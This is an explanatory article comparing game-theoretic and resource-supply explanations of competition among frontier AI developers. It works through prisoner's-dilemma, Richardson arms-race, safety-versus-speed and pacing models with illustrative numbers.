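# Game-theoretic and resource-based explanations of competition in AI development

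## What the two explanations claim

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) spend more each year, train stronger models in quick succession and often release them close together. One broad explanation is that each company is responding to what its rivals do or might do. The other is that computing power is profitable for any company that buys it, that the supply of chips, electricity and money determines how fast companies build, and that a company without rivals would behave in much the same way. An agreement among companies could slow them all down if they are speeding up because of one another. But if each is building because it is profitable, the agreement would require every company to give up something it wants regardless of its rivals, and a shortage of chips might slow them sooner.

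### What developers do

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Above all, it needs compute, which is the chips, data centres and power used to train and run AI models. Much of the world's compute belongs to hyperscalers, the few companies that own very large cloud data centres, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Google is both a hyperscaler and a frontier developer, while other frontier developers rent much of their compute.

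Four kinds of behaviour need explaining: how much developers spend, how fast they scale up training, when they release models, and how much effort they give to safety. Spending is the easiest to see. Most of it is capital expenditure, meaning spending on long-lived assets, here mostly chips, buildings and power equipment. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta will probably spend more than $720 billion on such assets in 2026, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI* (2026) that the compute used to train a frontier language model has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Developers can decide when to release a finished model far more quickly than they can decide to build a data centre. Safety effort is the staff time and compute they give to finding out whether a model is dangerous and making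 it less so. It is the hardest of the four to measure, because outsiders can count data centres but cannot easily see how a company divides its researchers' time.

### The race as a game

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. A game consists of players, the choices open to each, and payoffs, which are numbers for how good the result of each combination of choices is for each player. The game people most often use to describe an AI race is the prisoner's dilemma.

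Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) build a game from four quantities in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND. The players are two countries, but the arithmetic also applies to two companies. Each player chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace, which takes resources away from reducing risk. Whoever first develops artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most or all of the economic and military work that people do with their minds) receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower player's chance falls to x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents disasters such as losing control of the system.

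For illustration, suppose that A is 10, B is 2, x is a quarter and c is 1. In each cell below, the first number is the developer's expected payoff and the second is its rival's.

| | Rival: baseline | Rival: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer: baseline** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **Developer: accelerated** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

If the rival keeps to the baseline, the developer gets 7 by accelerating and 6 by keeping to the baseline. If the rival accelerates, the developer gets 5 by accelerating and 3 by keeping to the baseline. Accelerating is therefore better whatever the rival does. The same is true for the rival, so both accelerate and get 5 each, although they would get 6 each if both kept to the baseline. This outcome is an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone, but an equilibrium need not be good for any of the players.

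The trouble comes from an externality, a cost or benefit of one's action that falls on others. A developer that accelerates against a baseline rival gains 1, while the rival loses 3. Two of those points come from the rival's reduced chance of coming first and one from its share of the disaster cost. The developer considers neither loss.

In the model by Abraham and colleagues, the game is a prisoner's dilemma only while (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, which in this example means while c is below 2. If c rises from 1 to 3, a developer that accelerates alone gets 5, less than the 6 it would get by staying at the baseline. There are then two equilibria, one with both developers at the baseline and one with both accelerating, and the developers need to trust each other enough to settle on the better one. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game.

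An online essay, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, makes the same point with a probability of disaster in place of a fixed loss. If W is the gain from winning and D is the loss in a disaster, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a coordination game once the probability of disaster exceeds W/(W + D). For someone who thinks disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, that threshold is 10%.

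Payoffs can also fail to form a prisoner's dilemma because both players do better when both are unsafe. In each round of the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), playing unsafe is the better choice whatever the other player does, as in a prisoner's dilemma, but two unsafe players get 2 each and two safe players only 1 each. Game theorists call this Deadlock. The dilemma appears only over the whole race, because the risk of disaster accumulates. Two players who are always safe can expect 59 each, and two who are always unsafe can expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster, so mutual unsafe play becomes the worse result once the chance of disaster is above roughly 13%. Anyone who calls the AI race a prisoner's dilemma is therefore estimating how much developers want to win and how much they fear a disaster, and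 should defend that estimate.

### Behaviour without rivals

The two explanations differ most clearly in a case that nobody can observe, in which a frontier developer's rivals vanish. On an incentive-game explanation, the developer's behaviour would change, because it depends on what rivals do or what the developer expects them to do. On a resource explanation, its behaviour would hardly change, because it depends on the returns, prices and supply of inputs. The comparison has to hold chip prices and supplies fixed. Otherwise the rivals would leave their chips on the market, and the developer might buy more simply because they were cheaper.

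Asking what a developer would do if its rival vanished is a stronger test of whether rivalry affects its pace than asking what it would do if the rival slowed down. The developer in the table accelerates whatever its rival does, so it would still accelerate if the rival slowed down. Without any rival, it would be sure of 10 at the baseline pace and would get only 9 by accelerating, so it would keep to the baseline pace. A researcher who checked only whether developers speed up when others do would find no such response here and would wrongly conclude that rivalry played no part.

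Economists have used a similar test for decades. Beath, Katsoulacos and Ulph (1989), in *Strategic R&D Policy*, argued that the outcome of a technological race between firms or countries depends on a profit incentive and a competitive threat. Doraszelski (2008), in *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races*, defines the profit incentive as a firm's research effort when its rival makes none, and the competitive threat as its effort when the rival's is infinite. The rival matters more when the difference between these two levels of effort is larger.

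His own model quantifies this for two identical firms pursuing the same discovery, where more effort brings it sooner on average. When the winner takes everything, each firm's effort is 0.167, about double the 0.085 they would choose if they acted together. If the rival's effort is set to zero in the same equations, the firm's effort falls to about 0.11, so roughly a third of its effort is due to the rival. If the loser can instead copy the discovery immediately and for free, each firm's effort is only 0.073, less than the 0.11 it would make alone, because each would rather let the other do the work. An incentive-game explanation therefore covers both cases, since rivals can slow a developer down as well as speed it up. Which happens in AI depends a good deal on how cheaply a trailing company can copy the leader.

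### Richardson's equation

It would be convenient to have both explanations in one formula, and the study of arms races has long had something close to it. Lewis Fry Richardson was a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit during the First World War and began there to describe the causes of war in equations. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, ranks the result with the prisoner's dilemma as one of the two main tools for understanding arms races. For one country the equation is

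dx/dt = ky − ax + g

and the other country has a matching one, dy/dt = lx − by + h. Here x is the first country's level of arms, y is the second's, and dx/dt is the rate at which x changes. To apply it to AI, let x be what one developer spends on compute in a year and y what its rival spends.

The term ky is the response to the rival. The reaction coefficient k measures how much a developer changes its own spending or speed when a rival's changes by one unit. In this equation k acts as a rate, so the response builds up over time and, if nothing else changes, levels off at k/a for each unit of the rival's spending.

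The term −ax represents drag, which Richardson attributed to the fatigue and expense of keeping up defences. For an AI developer, the nearest equivalents are interest on debt, impatient investors and the difficulty of paying for more. Smith warns that a could also stand for bureaucratic inertia, or for the speed at which a country moves towards a level it has already decided on, with no change to the algebra.

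The last term, g, needs more adjustment. Richardson used it for a grievance against the other side. In the AI version it stands for a developer's own reasons: customers who will pay, models that improve with more compute, and the incentive to acquire compute, energy or money because they help with almost any goal. Later sections call this last reason instrumental pressure.

Two identical developers settle at a spending level of g/(a − k), provided k is smaller than a. When k is zero, this is g/a, the level each would reach alone, and when k is half of a, it is twice as high. If k is larger than a, spending climbs until something outside the equation stops it. Richardson also tried a version in which each side responds only to the gap between them, y − x. The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* show that spending in this version always settles, and that identical developers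 settle at the level each would reach alone. Wanting to keep level with a rival is therefore not enough to cause a runaway race.

The equation still needs a ceiling on x, because a developer can want more chips than anyone is able to deliver. At the ceiling, compute is the binding constraint, meaning the input whose shortage limits output. A stronger reaction to rivals would then raise the price of chips, or lengthen the queue for them, without changing x. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Microsoft recently lowered its planned capital expenditure for 2026 because other companies were late in delivering capacity. The ceiling for one developer can be well above its present share of supply. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, the top developers can for now grow faster than the world's total supply by taking a larger part of it, though not indefinitely.

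The dispute is about which of k, g, a and the ceiling accounts for most of what developers do. A mixed answer seems likelier than a pure one. A developer might have strong reasons of its own to build, decide to build somewhat more because of a rival, and get less than it wanted because the chips came late.

The two explanations are hard to tell apart by watching spending rise. Richardson tested his equation on the defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which together grew from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913, and the fit was very good. But Smith points out that the same curve could come from forces inside each country, or from both sides responding to a third country. Dieter Senghaas, one of the critics Smith cites, thought that arms races were "inner-directed", the product of each country's own armaments policy. In AI, a better chip might have the same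 effect as the third country, because it would give every developer a reason to spend more in the same year.

### Different answers for different behaviour

The balance need not be the same for all four kinds of behaviour. The largest data centres take about two years to build, so a developer that orders one is betting on demand and supply well in advance, and g and the ceiling may well dominate. A release date can move within days of a rival's announcement, so k can matter more. Speed is a separate choice, since a company with a lot of compute can still decide how hard to push with it. In the model of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose a speed at every moment, from zero (pausing) to one (racing, or developing at full speed). Speeds in between are called pacing, which means deliberately developing more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Of the four behaviours,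 safety effort probably depends most on incentives. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would take time and resources away from safety research, although a developer short of compute might cut back on safety even without a rival.

Companies and governments may also get different answers. Abraham and colleagues describe several overlapping races, among states, firms and researchers, each with its own incentives. A company has customers and lenders, and it can fail. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) considers states that choose between racing and pausing, with supremacy as the prize. A government that cares mostly about its position relative to another has a large k almost by definition. Governments can also limit each other's supply. When the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, it lowers the ceiling on y without limiting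 its own developers' x.

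## The case from incentives: trading safety for speed

A developer that is afraid of losing has an obvious reason to cut safety effort, because the same staff and compute could make its AI systems more capable. In several game-theoretic models, each developer chooses once, at the start of the race, how to divide its effort between safety and speed. Other models, such as the one in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let developers change pace as they go.

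### The original model

Much of the later work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute that was published in a journal in 2016. In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

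A team that builds a working AI gets a payoff of 1, and a disaster gives every team 0. If a rival builds a working AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. The parameter µ determines how much a team can gain by cutting corners. Differences in capability mostly decide the race when µ is large, but a team can win by taking risks when µ is small.

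Suppose there are two teams, µ and e are both 1, and neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this lack of information was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. If both teams choose the same safety level s, each wins half the time. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth se to it. But it also raises the risk of disaster in the half of races it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The gain and loss balance when s = µ/(2e), which here is one half. The race then ends in disaster half the time, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had chosen complete safety.

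If each team instead learns its own capability, a weak team must take more risk to have any chance of winning, while a strong one can be more careful. In the two-team equilibrium, a team with capability c chooses a safety level of c/(1 + e), up to a maximum of 1. The stronger team always wins. With µ and e still at 1, the winner's capability averages two-thirds, so its safety level averages one-third and the risk of disaster is two-thirds.

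If both teams know both capabilities, the leader cuts safety just far enough that the other team gains nothing by overtaking it. If the leader has a lead of Δ and a safety level of s, the other team must lower its own safety below s − Δ to overtake, which gives it a payoff just under s − Δ. Staying behind gives it s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. The two payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, so the leader chooses that safety level. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity (e = 1), the leader accepts an 80% risk of disaster to stay in front.

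The risk of disaster for two teams, averaged over all the capabilities they might have, is as follows.

| | No information | Each knows its own capability | Each knows both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| **µ = 1, e = 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **µ = 1, e = 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **µ = 2, e = 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In every row, the outcome is safest when teams know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities. A team without this information chooses one safety level for all situations, whereas a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close, has a reason to take more risk. Enmity and µ determine whether it is worse for teams to know only their own capabilities or everyone's.

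Enmity raises the risk because it raises the value of beating a rival, and extra teams usually raise the risk too. With five teams, no information and µ and e at 1, the risk is 80%, since each team wins only a fifth of the time and its own recklessness can cause a disaster only when it wins. Extra teams can lower the risk when teams know their own capabilities and µ is large. At µ = 4 and e = 0.5, the risk is 4.0% with five teams and 4.7% with two, because the winner among five is less likely to be a weak team that took a large risk.

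The result about information is the most surprising one and also the most fragile. In the model, the smallest lead in c − s guarantees victory. *Uncertainty, Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) adds luck, so that a lead only improves the odds of winning. Competitors who know each other's capabilities then cut more corners if they are level and fewer if they are far apart. The first effect is stronger only when small leads nearly always decide the race. When luck matters more, openness about capabilities often makes the race safer. The paper also drops the assumption that only the winner's AI can do harm. This makes the race more dangerous, because the losers tend to be the weaker teams that cut the most corners, and every team is tempted to rely on the others' caution.

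### Dividing a limited budget

In *Racing to the Precipice*, capability is a matter of luck. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) instead give each firm limited resources to divide between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), while spending on safety lowers what they call doom risk but delays arrival. They find that when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, the industry puts more of it into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in disaster once a firm reaches it.

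A firm with no competitors has only one reason to hurry: to get the benefits sooner. When a firm has competitors, moving faster also raises its chance of winning at their expense, and it has no reason to take their loss into account. The more firms there are, the more likely each is to lose the prize to a rival if it doesn't hurry.

A greatly simplified example with invented numbers has the same properties. Suppose the chance of disaster equals the share of the winning firm's budget spent on speed. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and the other firms get 0. If there is a disaster, every firm gets −1. Firms discount future payoffs at 5% a year. If every firm spent its whole budget on speed, AGI would arrive in two years on average. Dividing the same total budget among different numbers of firms gives these equilibrium results.

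| Firms | Share spent on speed (and chance of disaster) | Each firm's expected payoff when AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 14% | 0.71 |
| **2** | 22% | 0.17 |
| **3** | 25% | 0 |
| **4** | 26% | −0.08 |

The critical market size in this example is three firms. When AGI arrives, each firm can expect to gain if there are fewer than three and to lose if there are more, but they still race. In a four-firm race, each firm expects to lose 0.06 in present value, and all four would be better off if nobody built AGI. But if one firm stopped spending on speed while the other three carried on, it would expect to lose 0.18, because it would still suffer from any disaster and could no longer win.

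Dziuda gave the same reason in her school's article on the working paper (UChicago Harris, 2026): a firm that would suffer the catastrophe anyway may as well take part and hope to win. She and her co-authors think this helps explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology while investing billions in it. It would also explain why a firm might ask for regulation of the whole industry, because a common rule relieves it of pressure it cannot escape alone.

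Larger budgets always bring AGI sooner, but they also lower the risk of disaster when the number of firms is below the critical size and raise it when the number is above. If every firm in the example had ten times as much to spend, the chance of disaster would fall from 22% to 20% with two firms, stay at 25% with three and rise from 26% to 27% with four. Firms that expect to gain from AGI spend on speed partly out of impatience. When large budgets already bring AGI soon, impatience matters less and these firms can spend more on safety. Firms that expect to lose from AGI hold back in order to delay it, but when every firm is rich, one firm's restraint delays AGI so little that it is hardly worth the sacrifice.

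The supply of chips and money therefore matters even if rivalry drives firms' behaviour. A limit on compute would slow the industry in either case, but in a market with few firms it could also lead each to devote a smaller share of its resources to safety. UChicago Harris reports that the authors are wary of resource restrictions for this reason. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, so that they can pursue both safety and new capability.

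### How much of the speed comes from rivals

None of this measures the size of the effect, which Gan (2026) tries to estimate in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model covers the period from the first AI that can automate machine learning engineering to the first that surpasses the best human experts in every field. Each of three developers chooses a constant share of its compute to devote to research into stronger models, while safety research always gets 5%. Finishing early improves a developer's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a disaster at any one developer ruins all three.

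| | Compute given to research | Length of the period | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Developers race** | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **Speed does not affect who wins the prize** | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| **One rule sets the share for all** | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan explains the difference through the smallest reduction in danger that would persuade a developer to accept another month's delay. He measures danger by adding up the hazard rate, the chance each month of a disaster given that none has happened yet, over the whole period. Developers under a common rule would accept the delay if it lowered this total by 0.25 percentage points, enough to make up for receiving their money later. A racing developer would require 8.3 points. Of these, 0.25 again make up for the wait, 0.5 arise because the developer counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds, and 7.5 come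 from the contest for the prize.

By this calculation, rivalry is responsible for nearly all of the speed, but the result depends on assumed inputs. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing developers give half their compute to research, then set the strength of the contest to account for whatever part of that half the cost of waiting and the shared danger could not explain. He acknowledges that this largely fixes the contest's share of the 8.3 points.

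How much of the gap in disaster risk between racing and the common rule is due to the contest depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first accounts for 91% of the gap. If developers first count all the danger they cause, removing the contest accounts for only 39%. The order matters because the contest and developers' disregard for some of the danger they cause multiply each other's effects, and neither produces a fast race alone.

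The payoffs in Gan's model and in *Racing to the Precipice* don't include income from customers. In Gan's model, a developer with no prize to win by speed has little reason to hurry, since it gains nothing from selling a better AI system next year. In *Racing to the Precipice*, speed is valuable only for winning, so a team without rivals would choose complete safety. Both models therefore leave out much of what a resource explanation would count among a developer's own reasons for building. They can show how rivals might cause a developer to cut corners, but not that a developer without rivals would be slow.

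Gan also tests what happens if every developer has to spend more on safety. Raising the safety share from 5% to 25% lowers the chance of disaster from 75% to 54%. The chance would fall further if developers did not respond by racing faster. They put all of their remaining compute into research because they fear speed less when the process is safer. A rule that requires safety work but does not limit speed therefore loses part of its benefit.

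Gan's results on the number of developers partly agree with those of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. Developers give 11% of their compute to research when there are two of them, 50% when there are three and 95%, the most the model allows, when there are four. But in his model each newcomer brings its own compute, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool. Gan also assumes that the industry's total danger at any given research share stays the same as developers join. If each newcomer instead adds its own danger, a developer may do less research as the field grows, but the total risk still rises in all the cases he calculates.

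### When the least careful developer sets the risk

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper from Vanderbilt University, reaches a different conclusion about the number of players than *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, which Polborn co-wrote. In its model, each player chooses how loosely to restrict its technology. For AI, this might be how much a system may do without asking anyone. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger in competition, but past some unknown threshold it destroys everyone. The paper's historical example is the Manhattan Project, whose physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

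The risk of catastrophe depends only on the player with the loosest restrictions. Any other player can therefore loosen its own restrictions to that level and become more likely to win without adding risk. So in any equilibrium in which players do not choose at random, all of them have the same level of restriction, even if some worry about the danger more than others. The player most eager to win determines how strict that level can be, since it has the most to gain from loosening its restrictions further. Having no restrictions at all is always an equilibrium, because a player that adopted some on its own would be less likely to win and would not reduce the risk.

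Let π be the value of winning when a catastrophe costs 1, N the number of players, and α the extent to which a stronger technology decides the contest. Players can settle at a level short of complete recklessness only if

(N − 1)πα / (N(N + π)) ≤ ε

where ε is the percentage by which the chance of survival falls when restrictions become 1% looser. The left side is the pull of the contest. If α is large enough, no level short of the maximum satisfies the condition, even when every player values winning far less than it fears the catastrophe.

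The pull is zero with a single player and jumps when a second arrives. Polborn argues that two is the most dangerous number, since a small advantage is less likely to decide who wins in a larger field. But whether two is the most dangerous number depends on the size of the prize. With α at 2 and π at 0.5, the pull is 0.20 for two players and 0.15 for five. With π at 5, it is 0.71 for two and 0.83 for three. Two players are worse than three only if the value of winning is less than the harm from the catastrophe. Anyone who argues for merging developers to reduce risk therefore needs to estimate how much the developers want to win, as well as count them.

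### The length of the race

The distance to the finish also matters. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory to study a population of developers that copy whichever strategy earns more. A developer that works safely needs W rounds to finish the race. Safe development has a cost c in each round, while unsafe development has no such cost and is s times as fast. Each round brings a small benefit b, and the end of the race brings a large prize B. An unsafe developer loses everything with probability p. Developers can always be safe, always be unsafe, or start safe and then copy their opponent's last move.

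In a short race the prize outweighs everything else, so what matters is how quickly developers earn it and whether they keep it. Two safe developers share the prize after W rounds. Two unsafe developers share it s times as fast but lose it with probability p. Both are better off if both are safe when s(1 − p) is less than 1, which means that p is above 1 − 1/s.

To spread, safety also has to do well against unsafe developers. A safe developer gets half the prize against another safe developer and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets half the prize against another unsafe developer and all of it against a safe one, in each case s times as fast and with probability 1 − p. Before accounting for speed and risk, the unsafe developer's two payoffs add up to three times the safe developer's, so safety spreads only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s).

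If unsafe development is one and a half times as fast as safe development, the risk thresholds are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, everyone does better by taking the risk. Above 78%, developers learn to be safe without a regulator. Han and colleagues call the range between these thresholds the dilemma zone, where all would do better with safety but unsafe development spreads anyway. Adding developers widens the zone until no risk is high enough to make them safe without a regulator. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* and *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) use games with a similar choice and the same speed advantage.

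In long races, by contrast, safe strategies take over. In the main example, the prize is worth 10,000 and each round's benefit is worth 4. The prize averages 100 a round over a hundred rounds but only 0.01 a round over a million, so a reckless developer in the longer race would risk a steady income for very little. Developers play safe even at some levels of risk where everyone would gain from more daring, and in those cases Han and colleagues would encourage them to take risks. A developer's belief about how far off the prize is can therefore change its behaviour as much as the number of its rivals does. If many developers decide at the same time that the prize is close, they might all cut safety without reacting to one another.

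### Whether going slowly can pay

The AI researcher Katja Grace, in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, objects to comparing AI development to an arms race. One side can win an arms race by pulling ahead, but in an AI race the AI itself might win. She argues that whether a developer should hurry depends on how much safety it gains by going slowly, how much its safety work protects others, how badly losing would hurt it, how much danger each additional racer adds and how the others would react. Depending on these factors, going slowly can be the best choice even for a developer that thinks only of itself.

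Changing one payoff in the model of Armstrong and colleagues can show this. Suppose two teams have µ at 1 and no information, and let each choose between complete safety and a safety level of 0.8. A team that chooses 0.8 against a completely safe rival wins 68% of the time. The table gives one team's expected payoff, first when a rival's safe success is worth nothing to it and then when that success is worth 0.75.

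| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival's success worth 0: team is careful** | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| **Rival's success worth 0: team cuts corners** | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| **Rival's success worth 0.75: team is careful** | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| **Rival's success worth 0.75: team cuts corners** | 0.78 | 0.70 |

The upper half is a prisoner's dilemma. Cutting corners is better whatever the rival does, so both teams end with 0.40 when they could have had 0.50. In the lower half, being careful is better whatever the rival does. The technology and the danger are the same in both halves, which differ only in how much a team minds losing to a rival that succeeds.

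Firms can also have a commercial reason to wait. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can make firms release AI too early when being first brings an advantage, but can also make them hold back to learn from a rival's experiments. A developer that races may also get less from its safety research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that much of this research evaluates risks. Such evaluations are of little use if the developer will not slow down in response to a warning.

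The modellers can accept much of this. Han and colleagues find a range of conditions in which developers choose safety unprompted, and in *Racing to the Precipice* the risk for two ignorant teams falls from 50% to zero when enmity is halved. But they would reply that fear of disaster is not enough to make going slowly a developer's best choice. The four firms in the budget example still race, although each has a negative expected payoff from AGI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies similar reasoning to the United States and China. Because a catastrophe would strike both countries whichever of them caused it, the danger gives neither much reason to let the other go first, and the fear of coming second makes both undervalue waiting.

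Some also think the payoffs favour speed. Abraham and colleagues at RAND expect incentives to keep favouring acceleration. Leopold Aschenbrenner holds that being months behind could mean being left behind for good, and that an agreement to hold back would be very unstable. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* quotes him and disagrees. Aschenbrenner's view amounts to setting enmity close to 1, which seems more plausible for rival governments than for two companies in the same country, whose owners and staff would share in many of the benefits of a competitor's success.

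Much of the disagreement is about whether one developer's caution makes the world safer when the others don't slow down. In Polborn's model it does not, because the least cautious developer alone determines the risk, so a more cautious one gives up its chance of winning without making anyone safer. In Gan's model every developer adds its own risk, and slowing down removes some of it. Gan's assumption seems closer to AI if the main fear is an accident at any one of the companies. Polborn's fits better if one company is so much more reckless than the others that they hardly add to the risk.

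Rivals may respond to one developer's restraint by slowing down or speeding up. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when one firm convincingly commits to safety, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. In Gan's model, if there are only two developers, a small act of restraint by one always leads the other to slow down. With three developers, the rivals slow down only if the prize is more than three times what each developer keeps whether or not it wins. With four, the prize must be more than eight times that amount. If the prize is smaller, the rivals speed up.

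## The case from incentives: racing, pausing and pre-emption

How rivals respond to restraint depends on what they can see and how quickly they can change course. A model in which developers choose only once, at the start, leaves out both factors. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if all his competitors paused too. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, agreed but thought such a deal would be very hard to enforce. Researchers have recently used several models to study when developers who think this way would slow down voluntarily.

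### A race against a moving safety threshold

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two developers who watch each other and can change speed at any time. Each has a capability, A, which rises by one unit a year at full speed and stays constant during a pause. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and institutions, rises by g units a year, where g is less than one. There is no danger while both developers are at or below the threshold. While the more capable one is above it, disaster strikes at a hazard rate of λ and permanently ends both developers' profits. If the leader pauses above the threshold, its existing AI therefore stays dangerous until the threshold catches up.

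Until a disaster happens, developer i earns profit at the rate

exp(αA_i − βA_j)

where j is its rival. A developer's own progress raises its profit at the rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at the rate β. Since α is larger than β, both earn more when they advance together.

Suppose that α is 0.3, β is 0.1, g is 0.5, developers discount future profit at 0.25 a year, and λ is the same however far the leader is above the threshold. Both developers start exactly at the threshold. If both pace themselves to stay there, they face no danger and their profits grow at (0.3 − 0.1) × 0.5 = 0.10 a year, which is worth 1/(0.25 − 0.10), or 6.7 years of present profit. If both race forever, their profits grow at 0.20 a year for as long as they last, which is worth 1/(0.25 − 0.20 + λ) years of present profit.

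| Hazard rate a year | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.05** | 6.7 | 10.0 | Only racing |
| **0.12** | 6.7 | 5.9 | Racing and pacing |
| **0.20** | 6.7 | 4.0 | Only pacing |

Both developers earn more by pacing together than by racing together when the hazard rate exceeds (1 − g)(α − β), the extra growth in profit they get from racing together. Here that threshold is 0.10 a year. Below it, there is no equilibrium in which they keep pacing.

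Above that hazard rate, both developers would rather pace, but racing can still be an equilibrium. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.12 and the rival will race whatever happens. A developer level with this rival can't reduce the danger by slowing down, because the rival will be above the threshold anyway. A developer slightly ahead could keep both of them safe for a while by holding at the threshold until the rival draws level. But it would give up half a unit of capability a year, which would cost it 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 a year in profit growth. That is more than the 0.12 hazard it would avoid, so it races too.

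A developer facing a rival that never slows down does better by holding back only when the hazard rate exceeds (1 − g)α, which is 0.15 here. Fudenberg and Koh require an equilibrium to hold from every starting position, including one where a developer is slightly ahead, so racing no longer counts as an equilibrium above 0.15. Between 0.10 and 0.15, the developers have a coordination problem, and either may race merely because it expects the other to.

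Developers who would pace if they were at the threshold may not return to it once they are too far past it. In the example, two evenly matched developers facing a hazard rate of 0.12 will pause to let safety catch up if that takes no more than about seven months. If it would take longer, they prefer to keep racing permanently. At a hazard rate of 0.20, they will wait up to about two years. An agreement to pace is therefore easier to reach before capabilities are far ahead of safety.

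In an earlier dynamic model, Stafford and Trager (2022) found that when the rewards of leading are high, rival developers can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. They do so through a pact in which the trailing side gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. The leader has a reason to keep sharing because the trailing side can still resume the race.

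Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, because pacing then sacrifices less growth. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.75 in the example, one cutoff falls from 0.10 to 0.05 and the other from 0.15 to 0.075. But when the hazard rate rises steadily with distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh find that racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as a developer at full speed.

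### Seeing what a rival has built

Frontier developers have stronger models internally than the ones they sell. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* represents this with a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it, during which a rival can't see the model. A developer that secretly abandons pacing can race for the whole lag before its rival finds out. The rival then races in response but never catches up.

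Pacing can survive a longer lag when the danger is greater. In the worked example, it survives a lag of up to about eight months at a hazard rate of 0.105 a year, seventeen months at 0.11, and a little over three years at 0.12. At 0.15 or more it survives any lag, because racing is too dangerous to be worth it even with a hidden head start. Secrecy is therefore most damaging when pacing would be only just worthwhile even without secrecy. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that developers could gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for instance by having evaluators such as METR work inside the company.

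In an earlier model, published in July in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a developer that stops can never start again, but the danger ends once everyone has stopped. If each developer can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes further than the point where it would stop against a rival whose technology had frozen at the same level as its own. If they find out too slowly, it becomes an equilibrium for both to race until disaster strikes, because whoever stops first falls behind for too long.

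Learning sooner that a rival has stopped does not always help, however. Suppose each developer suspects that the other may never be willing to stop. The two could agree to stop on the same day, or one could stop first and trust the other to follow. Quick detection makes stopping first less risky, since a reasonable rival soon reciprocates. But it also makes it less risky to break a same-day agreement by continuing until the other has visibly stopped. If both developers reason this way, the agreement fails.

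Suppose two developers each put the chance that the other is reasonable at about 8%, and the other values are those Fudenberg and Koh use for illustration, with time measured in years. The developers can stop on an agreed date if a stop takes more than 2.3 years on average to detect. If detection takes less than about seven months, stopping first is worth the risk. For detection times between these two, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Such low trust is enough only because the example is so dangerous, with a hazard rate of 1 a year while development continues. In practice, a modest improvement in monitoring could undermine one kind of agreement before it is good enough to support the other.

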